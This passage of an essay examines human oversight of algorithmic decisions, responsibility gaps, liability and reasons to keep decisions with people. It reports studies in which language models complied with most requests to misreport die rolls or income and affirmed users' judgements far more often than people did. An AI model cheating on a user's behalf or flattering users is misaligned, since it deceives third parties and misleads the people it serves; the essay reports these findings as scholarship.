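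For each participant, the researchers measured the gap in accuracy between Black and white candidates and between men and women. Both gaps were smallest with the chart:

| | No AI | Recommendation | Recommendation and chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions per participant | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Accuracy | 60.2% | 59.4% | 59.8% |
| Average accuracy gap by race (points) | 26.6 | 16.7 | 11.1 |
| Average accuracy gap by sex (points) | 24.5 | 17.2 | 11.0 |
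| Usability score out of 100 | 75.8 | 72.8 | 65.2 |

Daish and colleagues conclude that the charts made decisions fairer. But participants made four times as many decisions with the chart as without AI, and small samples produce large accuracy gaps between races by chance. For an unbiased person who is right 60% of the time, the average gap would be about 27 points over 8 decisions (four for each race), about 19 over 16 and about 14 over 32. The reported gaps follow this pattern closely. The researchers ran a simulation beforehand and judged that the unequal numbers would not distort the results, but only a new experiment with equal numbers could show that the charts had any effect.

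Participants agreed with the AI in 59% of cases without the chart and 57% with it. The difference was not significant, so there is no good evidence that the chart reduced automation bias. Participants also found the version with the chart harder to use. A chart with real information about a real system could still help.

### The institution around the reviewer

Laux doubts that training individual reviewers is enough, and proposes designing human oversight of AI on the assumption that overseers will sometimes fail. Laux calls this "institutionalised distrust", drawing on the sociologist Piotr Sztompka's idea that democracies earn trust partly by building distrust into their institutions. Elections, courts and limited terms of office guard against people in power who turn out to be incompetent or corrupt.

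They can fail because they lack competence or because they have the wrong incentives. This applies to people who take part in the original decision, such as a doctor using AI advice, and to those who check it afterwards, such as auditors. An auditor who wants repeat business from an AI company, for example, has a reason to go easy on it. Laux offers six principles, mainly for public bodies:

| Principle | What it means for oversight |
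|---|---|
| Justification | The organisation gives reasons for using the system and evidence that its overseers can do their job |
| Periodical mandates | Auditors rotate, so that they don't become dependent on one client |
| Collective decisions | Several people decide together, so that one bad overseer does less damage |
| Limited competence of institutions | Oversight bodies have limited powers and check one another |
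| Justiciability and accountability | People affected can complain, appeal or go to court |
| Transparency | The public can find out how the oversight works and how well it performs |

The principles can conflict. Rotating auditors makes it harder for a company to win them over, but it also removes them just as they have learned how the system works. Laux expects the six principles to do more against bad incentives than against incompetence.

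The results of collective review also depend on the voting rule. In the earlier illustration, suppose three reviewers, each with d = 40% and f = 2%, judge every case independently, and two must object to overturn a decision. They correct about 35% of errors, slightly fewer than one reviewer would, but almost never overturn a correct decision. The error rate falls from 5% to about 3.4%. If there are two reviewers and either can overturn a decision alone, they correct 64% of errors but wrongly overturn almost 4% of correct decisions. The error rate rises to about 5.6%, worse than the machine alone. Real reviewers would not be fully independent, especially if they all saw the same recommendation first, so a panel would help less.

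Banks (2026) argues in *Humans-around-the-loop* that the quality of oversight depends on the relationships professionals have with one another, with the system's developers and with the people their decisions affect. A risk score can look so certain that a professional no longer asks a colleague for a second opinion. Chatbots may make this worse. In a study Banks cites, leading language models affirmed users' judgements 49% more often than people did. But professionals who work with developers can help correct the data and explain what the system gets wrong in practice.

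Banks's essay proposes a theory but does not test it, and the chatbot study does not show that risk scores isolate people. But the theory fits the warehouse case well. The person most likely to know about the illness is a shift supervisor or a workmate, and the manager will hear about it only if the two of them talk. *Judges-in-the-loop?* (Banks, 2026), an article on courts, similarly concludes that overseeing high-risk decision-support systems is too big a task for the judges who use them to manage alone.

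*Human rights in the loop* (Crick, 2026) proposes three tests for whether human involvement is real, which are controllability, authority and contestability. Crick, a scientific adviser to the British government writing in a personal capacity, was responding to a parliamentary committee's warning in September 2026 that merely having a human in the loop is not enough. The law has its own tests of human involvement, but these three are useful for examining any review process.

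Controllability means that a person has enough information and time to intervene, and that the system will respond. Australian officials lacked this when the computer cancelled benefits automatically. Authority means that the reviewer is allowed to act on their own judgement. Louisiana's parole board no longer has this authority for prisoners with moderate or high risk scores.

For a decision to be contestable, the person it affects needs to know that AI played a part, understand enough to challenge the result, and have somewhere effective to take the challenge. Contestability can also bring in information the reviewer lacks. The warehouse manager's file has no record of an illness, but the worker knows about it and could mention it if the company asked before sending the letter.

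## Who answers for a decision made with a machine

Suppose the company doesn't ask, and the worker who was ill loses the job. Everyone involved has an excuse. The programmers wrote software that counts items, and it counted them correctly. The company bought a product that did what the seller promised. The manager who signed the dismissal didn't know about the illness. If all these excuses are good, there is a responsibility gap, meaning that a machine's decision has caused harm and it seems unfair to blame any person for it.

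### The argument for a gap

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) begins with simpler products. Someone who uses a candle properly and burns the house down is responsible for the fire. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because nobody expects candles to do that. Instructions, whether written or understood, tell users what a product will do and so give them control over it.

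This does not work for machines that keep learning after they are sold. Matthias imagines a lift that adjusts itself to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an expensive meeting. By then the lift has changed its own settings, so the manufacturer could not have predicted or prevented the delay, even knowing that 97% of such lifts run close to their best.

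Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, makes a similar argument about war. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons to surrender. Blaming its programmers may be unfair, because they may have warned the army that it could attack the wrong targets, and its choices reflect their work less as it learns from experience. An officer can fairly be blamed for firing an artillery shell that lands in the wrong place, but this aircraft chooses its own targets, so it would be unfair to blame the officer who sent it. Sparrow also rules out blaming the aircraft, because blame makes sense only where punishment does, and nobody can punish a machine that cannot suffer.

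Put together, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. It is fair to blame people for a harm only if they knew the relevant facts, or should have known them, and had enough control to prevent it.
2. Learning systems cause some harms that their makers, owners and users could not have foreseen or prevented.
3. It makes no sense to blame the system.
4. So for some harms, there is nobody whom it is fair to blame.

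Sparrow concludes that using such weapons is unethical. Matthias thinks that societies will not give up learning machines, and that morality and law must therefore find a way to deal with the gap.

Premise 2 is weaker for most office software than for Matthias's lift. As Wilson and colleagues note, deployed decision systems apply what they learned in training. A model that has stopped learning can still surprise its makers, because they can find out what it has learned only by testing it, but they can do that before selling it. The warehouse system is an even easier case, because it can go wrong without any learning, and it was easy to foresee that workers sometimes fall ill. Somebody was careless, but it is hard to work out who. *Humans Outside the Loop* similarly argues that people choose the data, design, tests and tuning for AI in general, yet the law offers very few remedies when the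 product is unsafe.

### Sharing, accepting or denying responsibility

One reply to Sparrow is that several people can share responsibility. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, argues that the military chain of command already distributes it. In the warehouse case, a director set the target, a buyer never asked what data the software used, and a manager signed without ringing the worker. Each could be partly to blame. This reply works well when several people each made a small mistake, but it doesn't help if premise 2 is true of a particular harm and nobody made a mistake, because then there is no blame to share.

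Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose a "blank check", in which a person of sufficiently high standing accepts responsibility in advance for whatever the machines do. This partly answers Sparrow's worry that holding the officer responsible is unfair, since the person has volunteered. But the volunteer must be senior and really free to refuse. A site manager whose contract makes them responsible for all dismissals has not written such a check.

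An organisation can also answer for a harm when no individual is at fault. According to Matthias, calling someone responsible can mean that they should be able to explain what they intended and believed, or that they are a fair target for feelings such as resentment and gratitude. A company is an odd target for resentment, but it can explain a decision, reverse it and pay for the damage. Insurance and taxes already spread the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault.

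Some philosophers deny that there is a gap. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* argues that Sparrow's case rests on incoherent assumptions. It does sound strange that a machine could decide enough to excuse its commander but not enough to be responsible itself. Sparrow answers that child soldiers are in this position. They act on their own, so their commanders don't fully control them, but they are too young to be fully responsible for what they do. The comparison is a good one, but most people would readily blame the commander who recruited the children, and they could also blame whoever deployed the machine.

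Others accept that gaps in responsibility exist but doubt that every gap is bad. Matthias says nobody blames the technician steering a Mars rover if it falls into a hole because of a sandstorm and a 20-minute radio delay, and that seems right. Sparrow thinks deaths in war are different because grieving relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. A dismissal is somewhere in between, because the worker needs a reason and a way to get the job back but could manage without someone to blame.

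### Meaningful human control

An organisation can make a responsibility gap less likely in advance, rather than look for someone to blame afterwards. Meaningful human control, a term from debates about autonomous weapons, requires that a system respond to human reasons and that its conduct be traceable to a person who understood it and could influence it. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) calls these two necessary conditions tracking and tracing.

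Tracking means that the system responds to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances. We can check this by asking what the system would do if the facts were different. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies perfectly well, until someone noticed that it relied on snow in the background. Its answers were right, but because they depended on the snow rather than the animal, it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

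The warehouse system fails this test. If a worker's output fell because of illness rather than idleness, the reason for dismissal would disappear, but the system would still recommend it. The failure also affects the cases it gets right, because even when a worker really is idle, the system bases its recommendation on items per hour rather than on why output fell.

A company that secretly wanted to get rid of sick workers would be a different case, because the system would then track the company's reasons rather well. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss a commander who uses a weapon for an unlawful attack, knowing that it cannot comply with the laws of war. They consider the weapon to be under meaningful human control, which is why the commander is plainly guilty. So control makes it possible to hold someone responsible for a decision, but the decision can still be wrong.

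Tracing requires at least one person, among those who design or use the system, who is in a position to understand both what the system can do and what effects it may have, and also that others may rightly hold them to account for those effects. Knowledge and accountability can easily end up with different people. In the warehouse, the programmers know that the system has no sickness records, but assume that a manager will check. The manager knows that dismissals are the manager's responsibility, but assumes that the system has taken sickness into account. Nobody meets both requirements, so the tracing condition fails even though nobody meant any harm.

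Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2022), in *Meaningful human control*, describe a hiring system with the same weakness. It scores recorded interviews by candidates' facial expressions, choice of words and tone of voice, and the employer sets the pass mark. Neither the employer nor the candidates get an explanation of the scores, so even an employer willing to take responsibility does not know what it is taking responsibility for.

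Tracing can also lead back to an earlier choice. A drunk driver may be unable to drive safely at the moment of the crash, but is still responsible for having decided to drink. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven similarly think that users have a duty to check, before relying on a system, that it will let them do what they ought to, and that designers have a duty to make that check reasonably easy. The warehouse manager should have asked what information the system has about absence, and the software company should have put the answer somewhere easier to find than page 60 of a manual.

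Changing the surroundings can be easier than changing the system. Road planners could give self-driving cars their own lanes if the cars can't deal safely with cyclists. The warehouse could send every worker whose output suddenly drops to a supervisor for a conversation, and let the system make recommendations only about the rest.

### The moral crumple zone

When a decision made with a machine goes wrong, people usually blame someone, often the person who was closest to the machine. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares this person to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technology's reputation at the operator's expense.

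One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The operators thought the system had too much water and shut off emergency pumps that were cooling the reactor. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so they had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. Managers had also known for weeks about the clogged pipe that set off the accident and kept the reactor running. Newspapers mostly reported "human error", meaning the operators' error.

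In 2018, a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The software had failed to recognise her as a pedestrian, and Uber's system had disabled the car's built-in automatic braking, which would probably have stopped it in time. According to Harvard's JOLT Digest, Uber reached a settlement with her family, while prosecutors charged the safety driver, who had been streaming a television show. The driver was partly to blame, but Uber had hired someone to watch a car that almost always drove itself, a task people are known to do badly.

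Blame doesn't always fall on the operator. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses, and journalists and plaintiffs blamed the manufacturer. Elish points out that the news coverage came almost two years after the first overdose, by which time investigators had found the fault in the software. Moral crumple zones are more likely in the first days after a well-publicised accident, when the operator's actions are visible and the design flaws are not. A wrongful dismissal rarely makes the news, and the worker may never learn more about the decision than the manager's name on the letter.

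Elish writes about public perceptions of blame. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) addresses the law, and argues that lawmakers should recognise that some arrangements give a reviewer far more influence than others do. Otherwise, the law will make scapegoats of people for failures they could not have prevented.

### Reviewers installed for reassurance

The more serious part of the "humanwashing" charge is that a company may benefit from having a reviewer who changes nothing. Wilson and colleagues cite Ben Green, who has studied oversight policies for government algorithms. He argues that rules requiring human oversight let an agency adopt a flawed algorithm and point to the reviewer when it causes harm. Some European data protection rights apply only to decisions based solely on automated processing, so adding a person can remove those rights. Verfassungsblog (2025) warns that the EU's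 many requirements for human involvement may produce only the appearance of oversight.

Wilson and colleagues trace the word "loop" to control engineering. Someone steering a remote robot sees what it does, sends a correction and sees the result. A typical decision system doesn't provide this feedback. The warehouse manager signs the dismissal, the worker leaves, and the manager never learns that it was a mistake. A manager could keep approving decisions this way for years and sincerely believe that the reviews were working.

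They advise asking what effect the person has on the decisions and what evidence there is for it. This is fair to ask of any organisation, given how many errors reviewers miss in experiments. But a reviewer who rarely changes anything is not proof of humanwashing, because the system may be very accurate. The charge is justified when an organisation advertises the reviewer as a safeguard and has never tried to find out what effect the reviewer has.

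A reviewer like this is an ideal moral crumple zone. If the warehouse company states on its website that "a manager makes every final decision", it reassures workers but also sets the manager up to take the blame when a decision goes wrong.

### What delegation does to honesty

Handing a task to a machine can also change what people are willing to ask for. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, ran 13 experiments on this. In the first, 597 Americans saw ten rolls of a die and earned one cent for each point reported, so they could make more money by lying. Some reported the rolls themselves. Others had a simple program do it, and instructed it in one of three ways:

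| Who reported, and how | Share of participants who were honest |
|---|---|
| Participants reported the rolls themselves | About 95% |
| Program followed the participant's rule for each number | About 75% |
| Program learned from example data that the participant chose | About 50% |
| Program followed a dial that the participant set between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

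The results were almost the same in a second experiment with 801 people, who could choose whether to delegate. Köbis and colleagues think the vaguer instructions made cheating easier because participants could turn a dial towards profit without ever telling the program to lie.

The 15% figure needs some care because only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, so someone who set it at random would have counted as honest about 14% of the time. The main findings still held when the researchers used the reported rolls as the measure, so the scoring alone doesn't explain the effect, but the percentages make the effect look more precise than it is. The stakes were also tiny, at most 60 cents.

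In later experiments, participants wrote instructions in ordinary language for a person or an AI model. In the die-roll task, about a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, with no evidence that people asked machines to cheat more than they asked other people. People carried out only about 25% to 40% of the requests for full cheating, although they earned more by complying, while the models carried out about 95% in the die-roll task and 60% in a task about declaring income for tax. The most effective way to reduce the models' cheating was to end the instructions with an explicit ban, such as telling the model that it was not permitted to misreport rolls.

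The models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may refuse more often. Libert and colleagues, for instance, found that three of the seven models they tested never traded illegally. The dial experiment doesn't depend on how good the model is, because the participants themselves made the dishonest choice.

This suggests that people may create responsibility gaps for themselves. A director who would never write "dismiss anyone who falls ill" might happily set a system to "maximise output per worker" without asking how. The director could then truthfully say that nobody intended the dismissals that followed, but that is a poor excuse. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven make a comparison with a person who settles an important matter by tossing a coin and can't blame the coin for the result. Ignorance excuses people who could not have known better, but a director who picks a vague goal and avoids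 looking at the results could have known better.

### Liability according to control

Courts have to decide who pays, even if philosophers disagree about who is to blame. Botero Arcila, in *AI liability in Europe*, asks who should compensate someone when an AI tool supervised by a human resources professional discriminates against them. It is not obvious whether this should be the developer, the company that bought the tool or the professional's employer.

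In October 2026, the legal scholar Marnie Morella Silva Urdaneta proposed that fault-based liability should depend on who was actually able to control the process, whoever signed the decision. Legal Theory Blog's *Silva Urdaneta on Effective Human Oversight and Fault-Based Civil Liability* (2026) sets out the four conditions that an operator must meet to count as having had control:

- access to the relevant information
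- a working understanding of the system
- a real possibility of contradicting it
- effective power to intervene

A court would then ask whether the operator used that control. Records are useful evidence, but Silva Urdaneta doesn't treat them as a form of control. That seems right, because even a perfect log of a manager approving 40 dismissals in an hour proves only that the manager approved them.

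The warehouse manager fails the first condition and probably the second. But that does not settle who is liable, because the worker still has to show that the poor oversight caused the loss. This can be hard, since even a careful manager might have missed the illness. For such cases, Silva Urdaneta turns to the doctrine of loss of chance, which lets a court compensate someone for losing the chance of a better result. Suppose a proper review would have had a 60% chance of saving the job, and losing the job cost the worker €20,000. A court that awarded damages in proportion to the chance would award €12,000.

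When the manager lacked control, the court has to find out who controlled the technical and organisational conditions that mattered, because liability does not pass automatically to the company or the software supplier. The supplier is more likely to be liable if it hid the fact that the system ignored sickness, and the company if it knew this and gave its managers 90 seconds per file. Spanish and French rules on evidence and employers' liability differ enough that the same dismissal could end differently in the two countries.

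Companies may try to avoid liability by avoiding control, for example by never asking how their software works. The proposal can address this if courts treat the decision to remain ignorant as something the company controlled. However, a dismissed worker would probably struggle to prove what the company controlled without access to its records.

### Whether the role-holder must make each decision

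Some critics of autonomous weapons, including the philosopher Peter Asaro, hold that control requires a person to decide on each attack shortly before it happens. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven disagree, arguing that someone can control an outcome from a distance, through machines and other people, if the tracking and tracing conditions hold. They add that official procedures aren't enough to ensure control, because a commander may follow every procedure and still misunderstand the weapon.

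Their view fits the warehouse better. A manager who signs 40 dismissals in an hour formally makes each decision but can answer for hardly any of them. A personnel director might sign none of them, but know that the system has no sickness records and make sure that a supervisor speaks to every worker before a dismissal goes ahead. The director might also check a sample of dismissals afterwards and be able to suspend the system. This person can fairly take the blame for a wrongful dismissal and has a good chance of preventing one.

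The holder of a decision role can be responsible without making every decision, but they must know what the system leaves out, have the authority and time to act on it, and accept in advance that they will answer for the results. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues argue that people should bear only as much responsibility as their ability and authority to control the system allow.

Individual cases still matter because whoever is responsible for a decision has to justify it to the person it affects. If the dismissed worker asks "why me?", the director can't answer by citing the system's average accuracy. Someone has to be able to open that worker's file, find out why they were dismissed, and give the job back if the reason was bad.

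## Reasons to keep decisions with people even if machines decide well

Suppose the warehouse software improves until it makes no more mistakes than a good manager. It has the sickness records, and a director answers for what it does. Many objections to automated dismissal would then no longer apply, because they concern the software's mistakes. Some philosophers and lawyers think a person should still make the decision, for reasons that don't depend on the software being inaccurate.

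### Weizenbaum and Moor

Joseph Weizenbaum, the computer scientist who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA, argued in 1976 that computers ought not to do the work of judges or psychiatrists. He accepted that they might sometimes reach correct decisions, but "always and necessarily on bases no human being should be willing to accept" (quoted in Moor, 1979, *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?*). His reason was that a computer is an outsider to human life, much as a traveller can be to another culture.

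Moor, a philosopher, replied that this confuses a lack of information with a lack of competence. A foreign doctor may treat people better than anyone in their own community can, and a computer that never has an infection may be very good at choosing antibiotics. He wanted evidence of competence, and the kind of evidence depends on the decision. If someone keeps picking winning horses, it hardly matters whether they can explain how. But nobody can count a professor's correct and incorrect grades, so we have to look at the professor's reasons. Moor gave the example of MYCIN, a program that used more than 200 rules to recommend antibiotics and could show a doctor the reasons for its advice. Experts found its recommendations acceptable in 75% of cases.

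This is a good answer to Weizenbaum's "always and necessarily", but it is less reassuring about language models. MYCIN's explanations came from the rules it had used, while a language model can write a good justification that has little to do with how it made its choice.

Moor also rejected three tempting rules:

| Proposed rule: computers should never make decisions that... | Moor's counterexample |
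|---|---|
| people want to make | A computer diagnoses patients far better than doctors who would like to do it themselves |
| people make more competently | The work is so boring or dangerous that sparing people from it is worth some loss of competence |
| people cannot override | Computers drive safely, and accidents soar whenever people take over |

Moor thought the only decisions computers should never make are what our basic goals and values are, and which of them come first. People need those goals to judge everything else, including whether a computer is any use. He thought this left computers plenty to do, since people rarely change their basic goals.

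Johnson (2025), in *Moor's 'Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?'*, doubts that people can separate values from computer decision-making in this way, because the two are intertwined. The warehouse managers, for example, might tell the software that health matters more than output without saying how many months of illness a worker may have before dismissal becomes fair. If the software decides that, it is ranking values in each worker's case. Moor could answer that people can set this priority too, once they notice it. But they would have to keep looking for such choices, and companies have reasons not to. Moor imagined a spokesman announcing that a computer had decided on a 20% layoff, when it had only identified the fifth of the staff with the least seniority.

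### Deciding for moral reasons

In 2015, the philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser published two arguments against autonomous weapons that were meant to hold however good the technology became. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should we stop killer robots?* (2015), a blog post by the philosopher John Danaher, sets out one of them:

1. A machine can exercise moral judgement only if people can reduce moral judgement to a complete list of principles.
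2. People cannot do that.
3. So a machine cannot exercise moral judgement.

The second premise has respectable support from philosophers such as John McDowell, who argued that however subtle a moral code is, applying it mechanically will sometimes strike us as wrong. Danaher objects to the first premise because a machine can learn from examples without anyone writing the principles down. This objection has grown stronger since 2015, because language models now discuss moral dilemmas without a list of principles from their makers. Discussing dilemmas doesn't show that they exercise moral judgement, but we can no longer conclude that they can't just because they lack a list.

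The three philosophers face the harder question of why moral judgement matters if the results are worse. Danaher imagines a soldier with sound moral judgement who is slow, misreads the situation and picks the wrong target 20% of the time, and a machine that cannot use moral reasons but picks the wrong target 5% of the time. Sending the soldier rather than the machine would require a good argument.

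Their other argument is that acting rightly in war requires acting for the right reasons, and a machine does not act for moral reasons at all. They compare the machine with two human soldiers. One hates an ethnic group and is delighted that a just war lets him kill its members legally. The other is a sociopath who follows the rules but is unmoved by anything moral. Both might shoot only legitimate targets, but most of us would be uneasy about an army that recruited such people as a matter of policy.

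*Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* (2022) counters that soldiers don't always act for the right reasons, so a machine that cannot act for a wrong one may be morally preferable to troops who might. The point also applies to offices, where a manager may fire someone out of dislike.

I think the reply succeeds against the comparison with the racist, because the racist has bad reasons and the machine has none. The sociopath is a closer match, but part of our unease about him is surely worry about his future conduct, since we expect him to do something terrible when nobody is watching. If we were certain he would always behave well, we would probably still feel some unease, though less. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser claim only that the lack of moral reasons is a strong objection, which much better results could outweigh.

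Jenkins and Purves (2016), in *A Dilemma for Moral Deliberation in AI*, look beyond war to decisions about how to distribute benefits and burdens. *Moral Responsibility and Decision-making Computers*, from the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI, argues that people know torture is wrong partly because they have felt pain, so a computer without feelings could know this only superficially. That reason would apply to any job, though the essay accepts that the computer's decisions may be no worse. A deeper grasp of suffering seems unlikely to add much to a routine prescription renewal, but it could matter more to someone about to lose their job or their liberty.

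### Being judged by someone who understands

*Bearing the Moral Weight* (Susienka 2026) gives the fullest recent version of this idea. It starts from "recognition respect", the respect that people are owed simply as human moral agents. When a decision affects the core of someone's life, such as a life sentence or a refusal to pay for life-saving treatment, Susienka thinks this respect requires a person to "bear the moral weight". That person has to make the decision their own, understanding what it will mean for the individual affected, and then communicate it. In Susienka's view, an AI system can't do this because it has no self-consciousness or emotions and does not share human vulnerability. On this view, the system's decision fails to show the required respect even when human experts would have made the same one, whereas a responsibility gap arises only when something goes wrong.

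The duty is strongest where a relationship already exists, such as between a doctor and a patient or a judge and a defendant. Susienka also thinks that people who hand over such decisions degrade themselves, because they give up a responsibility that is theirs.

Some people favour AI decisions because human judges and loan officers are often biased. Susienka replies first that people still make the moral choices, only earlier and out of sight. For example, a bank may build its system to avoid risky loans and accept that it will also turn away some reliable borrowers. Susienka's second reply is that if we hand decisions to machines, we give up on becoming fairer ourselves. This second reply does little to help an applicant whom a prejudiced loan officer turns down now. Susienka partly accepts this, and would let people with a history of biased treatment have an AI judge if they want one. This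 concession is important because it makes a human decision something that people can claim or decline for themselves.

It is also unclear how much a human signature would help. Nevada planned to have an AI tool read the transcripts and evidence from unemployment benefit hearings and draft a ruling for a human referee to sign. According to AUSPUBLAW's *Reason giving without reasoners* (2025), the aim was to cut the process from three hours to five minutes. A referee who disagreed would revise the ruling, and the agency would then investigate the discrepancy. A claimant who asked for reasons would get the tool's analysis, signed by the referee. Even a referee who agreed with all of it would have had very little time to think the case through independently.

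Cox (2026), writing in the *Arizona State Law Journal*, argues that human judges cannot provide the kind of explanation that critics demand of machines, so that demand is no reason to prefer human judges. This doesn't defeat Susienka's argument, because a judge can take on a decision without being able to report exactly what produced it. But human judges may also fall short of Susienka's standard. A judge who hands down thirty sentences in a morning may not feel the weight of any of them. If respect requires judges to feel that weight, many human decisions fail to show it, but if judges need only be the kind of being who could feel it, the defendant seems to get little.

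### Huq's case against a general right

If Susienka is right, people have a moral right to a human decision in at least some high-stakes cases. Susienka cites Huq's *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020) as advocating such a right, but Huq mostly argues against it, finding that none of the possible justifications, including accuracy, supports a general right.

On dignity, Huq points out that a human hearing can be humiliating. A powerful stranger discusses your failings, possibly in public, and may dislike you. People who claim welfare often face stigma, and some might find an impersonal system easier.

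The most sympathetic case for a right to a human decision is Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused housing assistance because an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The mistake came to light only because one conscientious person looked into it. Huq points out that people the system had correctly refused would use the same right. These people, whom Huq calls the Elizabeth Taylors, would also say the refusal was a mistake, and an official has no easy way to tell the two groups apart. People with more money or knowledge would probably appeal more often. If an undeserving claimant wins, someone in need may go without help. Correcting one person's file also leaves the faulty data in place for the next applicant. Huq prefers a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", made by a system that does not rely on flawed data and that meets common industry standards.

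Huq argues persuasively that a right of appeal to a person may not reduce errors overall, but the argument does very little for Catherine Taylor. Huq says the question is whether a flawed system classified her, and the error does not by itself show that anyone wronged her. She could reasonably want both the audit and her home. An agency can also correct a false record without asking an official to reconsider the whole decision, which would help her and offer much less to people like Elizabeth Taylor.

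Huq and Susienka also disagree about statistics. Susienka objects to judging people by their postcode or by what happened to similar people. Huq answers that people generalise too, and that a machine can take individual evidence into account. But Huq does find one difference between kinds of evidence. If a laptop's screensaver is blue nine-tenths of the time, an owner who is out can believe it is blue because of the odds, while a friend who walks past can believe it because the screen looks blue. If the screen had been another colour, the friend would have noticed, but the owner would still have believed it was blue. Statistical evidence about a person is like the owner's belief, because it would be the same whatever that person had done.

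Huq thinks this matters when the state penalises people for past conduct, because a penalty that doesn't depend on what they did can't deter anyone. It matters less for predictions, such as whether a defendant will return to court. In the warehouse, suppose the software recommended dismissing a worker for theft because most people with the same shift pattern had stolen. Even if the software were usually right, an honest worker on those shifts would have a serious complaint, and would have gained nothing from their honesty.

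Huq and Susienka agree more than their conclusions suggest. Huq, writing before the current language models, thinks machines should not make decisions with an ethical element for the foreseeable future. Susienka asks for a right to a human decision only in some high-stakes cases and leaves the public to settle which. They disagree about a large middle ground of decisions like parole, which Huq treats mainly as predictions and Susienka as judgements about a person.

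Shany (2023) compares the case for this right with past justifications for new human rights, which relied on moral claims, an analysis of the problem and broad political support.

### Laws that somebody has to apply

Democratic legitimacy can seem a weak reason to keep individual decisions with people, because a legislature can vote to let software decide. Louisiana's did so when it made getting a parole hearing depend on a risk score. The vote gives the arrangement some authority, regardless of the score's merits.

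Susienka's argument is about how people respond to laws after the vote. It draws on the legal scholar Norman Spaulding, who holds that in a free society, any statement of what the law requires also raises the question of whether to follow it. People who apply a law to others see what it does to them, and may object or refuse. Susienka mentions Americans who defied the Fugitive Slave Act, which required the return of people who had escaped from slavery, and juries that acquit a defendant because they think the law is wrong. A perfectly accurate system for enforcing the Fugitive Slave Act would have returned everyone who had escaped. Susienka also cites the philosopher John Dewey, who thought democracy breaks down when people feel shut out and lose their sense of "effective responsibility" for their society.

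But discretion also lets officials ignore good laws. Huq notes that after the US Supreme Court gave federal judges more freedom over sentences in 2005, the differences between judges' sentences increased sharply, and some studies found that racial disparities did too. Huq also argues that a political system can create other opportunities for reconsideration. For example, a legislature could review a sample of automated decisions every year.

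Somebody has to notice when a rule is producing bad results. A member of Louisiana's parole board questioned Alonzo Allen's risk score at his hearing, but prisoners with that score no longer get hearings, so board members can't raise such questions there.

### What people lose when they stop deciding

People learn to make decisions by making them. Susienka expects that if software takes over, employers will have less reason to hire and train people for the work. Eventually there may be nobody who can tell when the software is wrong, or do the job if it fails. MIT Sloan Management Review's *What humans lose when we let AI decide* also warns that people are replacing their own judgement with calculations from data.

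People give up skills all the time and are often better off, but skill matters more where an organisation relies on human review. In the emissions experiment, for instance, untrained reviewers missed most of the errors that took some knowledge of accounting to spot. People still play chess because they enjoy it, even though computers have been unbeatable for years, but few are likely to keep doing benefit assessments for the same reason.

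Susienka is also concerned about moral habits, arguing that someone who regularly has to tell patients or defendants what will happen to them has to keep thinking about whether it is right. This prediction is plausible, but Susienka offers no measurements to support it. An employer could preserve much of the skill by having people decide a random sample of cases from scratch, but this would not protect the dignity of the people in the other cases.

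### Control that is hard to take back

Human decisions are slow and expensive, which limits what an organisation can do to people. An agency that needs an official to decide every benefit cancellation can cancel only as many as its officials have time to decide. Huq makes this point about armed drones, and suggests there might be an obligation to keep a person involved if that led to fewer attacks without seriously harming the war effort. Each official could also refuse an order or tell a journalist about it.

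Machine learning also tends to favour those who already have power, because it needs large amounts of data and computing. Huq shares this concern but doubts that an individual right would help, since scattered individuals rarely coordinate in using their rights against a state or a large company. Huq would rather break up the concentrations of power directly. This objection is sound for a right that people have to invoke, but it has less force against a rule that an official must make every decision of a certain kind, because that rule applies whether or not anyone complains.

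*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) finds it unclear which consequential decisions AI developers will reserve for people however capable their AI agents become. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is considering human approval for "certain decisions" as agents do more of its research, but has not said which. The paper argues that outsiders should be able to find out which decisions are reserved, whether staff approve them without proper review, and whether an agent has ever made one.

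People who rubber-stamp a machine's decisions can lose control without ever deciding to give it up. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) warns that a person can keep nominal authority over a decision but have no moral connection to the result. It proposes that software let routine tasks through easily but require the person to give a justification or do manual work when the software is uncertain or something unforeseen happens.

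Moor's example of cars that nobody may override is compatible with keeping decisions with people, because a society could forbid individual drivers to take the wheel and still be able to withdraw the cars the next year if they turned out badly. The greater danger is an arrangement that nobody can end. A company that has let go of everyone who understood dismissals may be unable to stop using the software that decides them, even though the software has an off button.

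### Where to draw the line

None of these arguments covers every decision, so anyone who accepts them has to say which decisions they do cover. The philosopher Scott Robbins thinks that writers on meaningful human control have skipped this step. In *What machines shouldn’t do*, he argues that we must ask whether an output is appropriate for a machine at all before working out how to keep control of it. He concludes that machines should not evaluate. In a talk also titled *What Machines Shouldn’t Do* (2023), his examples of machines with a significant impact on people's lives include those that evaluate loan applications and criminals awaiting sentence. In the warehouse, "picked 60 items an hour" would be a description, and "is a poor worker" an evaluation.

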